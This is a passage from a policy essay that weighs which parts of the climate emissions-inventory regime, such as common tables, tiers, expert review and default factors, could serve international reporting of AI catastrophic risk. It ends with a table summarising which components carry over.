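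A better response is to separate the two kinds of number. States could make binding commitments on the lines they can count, such as computing power, results on agreed tests and incidents under an agreed definition. For the risk estimate, they would agree only on the structure, and each government would enter its own values for the steps. The table might then show, for example, that two governments differ by a factor of five on the number of attackers and agree on everything else. They would not have a common risk figure, but they would know which value to argue about.

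Even with the numbers separated, the risk estimate is still a forecast. The climate regime is a poor model for forecasts because its rules for projections lack detail and normally exclude them from judgements about progress. The food insecurity ratings in Fournier-Tombs's table are a closer precedent. They place countries on a five-level scale, and a rating above a set level can trigger help before a famine begins. But food crises are common enough for analysts to learn from their mistakes, and a government with a bad rating may receive aid. A government that reported a high AI risk would be more likely to face demands to restrict its companies.

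If states can't trust any single forecast, they could average several. Jackson and colleagues cite a technique from weather and climate research called Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Suppose one risk model puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent. If the first has a weight of three-quarters, the average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5, or 2 per cent. With equal weights, it is 3 per cent. Weather forecasters can calculate the weights from thousands of past days. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so experts would have to choose the weights, and governments would argue about the weights too.

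#### Methods that go out of date

The IPCC accepted the 2006 guidelines more than seven years before the decision that put them into use for Annex I parties. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double twelve times in seven years, going from one hour to about two years of a person's full-time work. A manual written at the start would describe risks from systems no longer in use.

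Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report broadly agreed that changes in the evidence should trigger updates to a risk model and that a fixed calendar was not enough, but they did not settle how often to update. Triggers could include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a basic assumption. Participants also wanted modellers to keep a register of assumptions, with the evidence for each one and the modellers' confidence in it. An entry might read "stage two of the attack needs a skilled person", with a note of the test result that would overturn it. If a new AI model produces that result, the modellers can see which estimates to redo and leave the rest alone.

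For this to work, states would have to delegate some power to a technical body. A treaty on AI could set the parts that go out of date slowly, such as the reporting categories, the notation keys and the duty to document sources. The technical body could then replace tests and estimates without new negotiations. Governments might hesitate to give unelected specialists that much control over figures that affect their companies, but without this delegation the tests would become obsolete.

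#### Systems that change after testing

The risk from an AI model depends on how people use it, whereas a tonne of lignite contains the same amount of carbon whoever burns it. A model may be harmless in a chat window but dangerous when someone connects it to other software and lets it act alone. The UN panel therefore wants evaluators to assess the whole deployed system, including its tools and users. One model could need many risk factors, and a government would know only some of the ways people use it.

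Models that anyone can download make this harder. Their makers cannot withdraw them or see how people use them, and others can retrain them to remove safeguards. A company in one country might publish a model that someone in a second country modifies, and a criminal in a third might use it against victims in a fourth.

Harm from greenhouse gases crosses borders, but states can still report emissions nationally because inventories count them at their source, regardless of where the damage falls. Cross-border harm from AI therefore doesn't rule out national reports, though some people conclude that it does. States would need a rule for deciding where the source is, like the one that assigns emissions from petrol to the country where it is sold.

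Ignoring where the damage falls would be a mistake for AI, because countries differ in how well they can protect themselves. A country that uses little AI can still be harmed by a cyberattack from abroad or an engineered pandemic, and the UN panel considers poorer countries especially vulnerable to misuse because their defences are weaker. The Global Observatory article suggests that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk, which may be true of mistakes by systems used at home, such as a faulty medical chatbot, but is not true of these threats. A common method would therefore need one set of lines for the systems that a country's developers build and host and another for the country's exposure to systems from anywhere, though inventories offer no model for the second set.

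### Premise 4: states would take part

Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, but few build advanced AI. According to the UN panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The two countries together made 88 per cent of the models and have 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known clusters. When the United States stopped submitting its inventory, the world lost the official figures for roughly a tenth of its emissions. If it refused to report on AI, the common table would lack more than half of the notable models. Perlo acknowledges that climate politics has no direct parallel to this concentration.

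Concentration could also make an agreement simpler. Only two governments would have to join for the table to cover most of the models, just as a few producing countries could decide whether ozone-destroying chemicals stayed in use. But those two governments are rivals, and each would worry about giving the other information with military value. The World Internet Conference itself criticises "technological blockades" and export controls, which suggests there is little trust between them.

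States joined the inventory system on easy terms, with no binding limits and with financial help for poorer countries. The Montreal Protocol also applied pressure by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. Both methods are available for AI. Governments that buy AI services could require a reviewed risk report before allowing a foreign model onto their market. Christoph suggests spending the revenue from permit auctions on evaluation in countries that cannot afford it.

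The early climate reports also suggest that states might accept common counting for AI more readily before they negotiate limits, because a government risks less by reporting a figure when no limit depends on it yet. But a government that expects a later limit on computing power has a reason to define "computing power" narrowly from the beginning.

#### Secret evidence

Inventory compilers deal with confidential data from a few factories, but for advanced AI such secrecy would be normal. The UN panel found that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. Pouget and colleagues noted that the British-led scientific report on AI safety had no way to use classified or proprietary data.

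Military AI is a further gap, because the General Assembly's resolution limits the panel to non-military subjects. The panel reads this as excluding chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military domain. Climate negotiators also made an exception, keeping multilateral operations under the UN Charter out of national totals, but those operations account for very little of the world's emissions. The military share of AI risk could be large, and nobody outside the governments concerned can estimate it.

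Workable arrangements exist for commercial secrets. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop supported sharing general findings widely and sharing detailed scenarios and numbers only with trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model would often be more useful to others than its exact values, and less sensitive. In the sample table, the public might see that scenario A has four factors and a range of $32 million to $520 million. International reviewers would see the value of each factor, and only a few people with security clearance would read the description of the attack.

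Companies also need a reason to be frank. If a developer reports a weakness before it has a remedy, the report could become evidence in a lawsuit. The workshop participants suggested legal protection for disclosures made in good faith, and a neutral body to receive them. They cited aviation, where NASA collects safety reports so that people do not have to report directly to the regulator. These measures would not help with a government that hides its most capable system, because reviewers could not discover the system from the documents the government submits.

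#### Pressure on the figures

States may take part and then try to skew the results. Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop participants saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC that could combine independently developed risk models. But they also saw a weakness in the IPCC's reliance on consensus, which lets governments that prefer low estimates press for them. The paper describes IPCC reports as having understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. An equivalent body for AI would face similar pressure from developers and the governments that back them.

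Pouget and colleagues explain where such pressure enters the IPCC's work. Representatives of 195 governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, in an assessment cycle that usually takes five to seven years. Political interests can do the most damage where the science is least certain, for example in assigning likelihoods to future scenarios. A common method for AI risk would consist largely of assigning such likelihoods.

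The complaint is about assessment reports, and inventory guidelines have been better protected. A country with many cattle would like a low default emission factor for methane, but measurements from respiration chambers limit how low it can go, and the same default applies to the country's neighbours. A default for the harm from an advanced AI model would have no such measurements to limit it and would affect mainly two countries.

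Separating the roles would help. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the first risk model for their own systems, and outside evaluators to challenge it with independent information. No organisation would both advise a developer and audit it. The participants also expected that a small expert body could work faster and resist pressure, but that governments outside it might not trust its results or give it the data it needs. The climate regime compromises by letting the parties decide whether to adopt the IPCC's methods, but not negotiate individual factors.

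### Why now

Chatham House (2026) doubts that better summits or clearer principles can produce global rules for AI. In its view, lasting regimes seldom come from foresight alone and more often follow a disaster, as nuclear safety rules followed Chernobyl. A crisis could lead governments to cooperate in ways that had seemed impossible. On this account, negotiating a common method today is a waste of officials' time.

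Chernobyl is a better example for the other side. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the explosion. They could move that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting such accidents in January 1985. Few governments had paid attention to the guidelines, but the definitions were ready when governments wanted a treaty. Perlo makes a similar case for AI and wants governments to have a draft agreement ready in case severe risks materialise.

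The UN panel calls the timing problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" at the launch of the panel's report (United Nations, 2026).

An early method can also do harm. The Annex I list stayed in use long after countries' incomes had changed, and a bad early definition of a "large model" could last as long. An official risk figure might falsely reassure people, especially if it covers only the scenarios that modellers found easy to estimate.

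These dangers are a stronger reason to avoid a binding method than to put off starting work. Ten or so governments could try out a draft table for AI, as 35 countries did with the first IPCC guidelines. They could publish it with the gaps marked, and find out which lines they can fill in and where their figures differ. They would lose little if the trial failed, and the failure would show that the objections to applying the procedure to AI are correct.

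### Which components carry over

| Component of the climate regime | Does it carry over to AI risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Common tables and notation keys | Yes | They separate a true zero from a missing estimate, whatever the subject. |
| Tiers of method | Yes | Some states can test advanced models themselves and others cannot. |
| Money and flexibility for poorer states | Yes | Without them, most countries could not report their exposure. |
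| Rule against counting projections as progress | Yes | A government should not get credit for forecasting that its risk will fall. |
| Activity data × emission factor | With changes | Attempts and computing power are partly countable, but the harm from each rests on judgement. |
| Key categories | With changes | States can rank scenarios by estimated harm, but cannot take 95 per cent of an unknown total. |
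| Uncertainty ranges | With changes | Simulation works within one risk model. Disagreement between models needs separate treatment. |
| Recalculation | With changes | Evaluators can run new tests on old models only if developers keep them available. |
| Territorial rule | With changes | States need one set of lines for the systems they host and another for their exposure. |
| Expert review | With changes | Reviewers can check documents and calculations, but need security clearance and access to the models. |
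| Handling of confidential data | With changes | Secret evidence would be the norm, and some of it could help an attacker. |
| Revision of the manual by decision of all parties | No | Tests can become obsolete before the parties next meet. |
| Default factors | No, for now | Nobody has measured the harm from an AI system as researchers measure methane from a cow. |
| Adjustment of bad figures by reviewers | No, for now | Reviewers would have no credible value to put in place of the government's. |
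| Exchange rate between gases | No | Physics does not fix how many power failures equal one pandemic. |
| Credits measured against a baseline | No | Nobody can observe the risk that would have existed without a policy, so governments could inflate it. |
| Check against the atmosphere | No | Trials can test single steps of a risk model, but nothing measures the total risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. |
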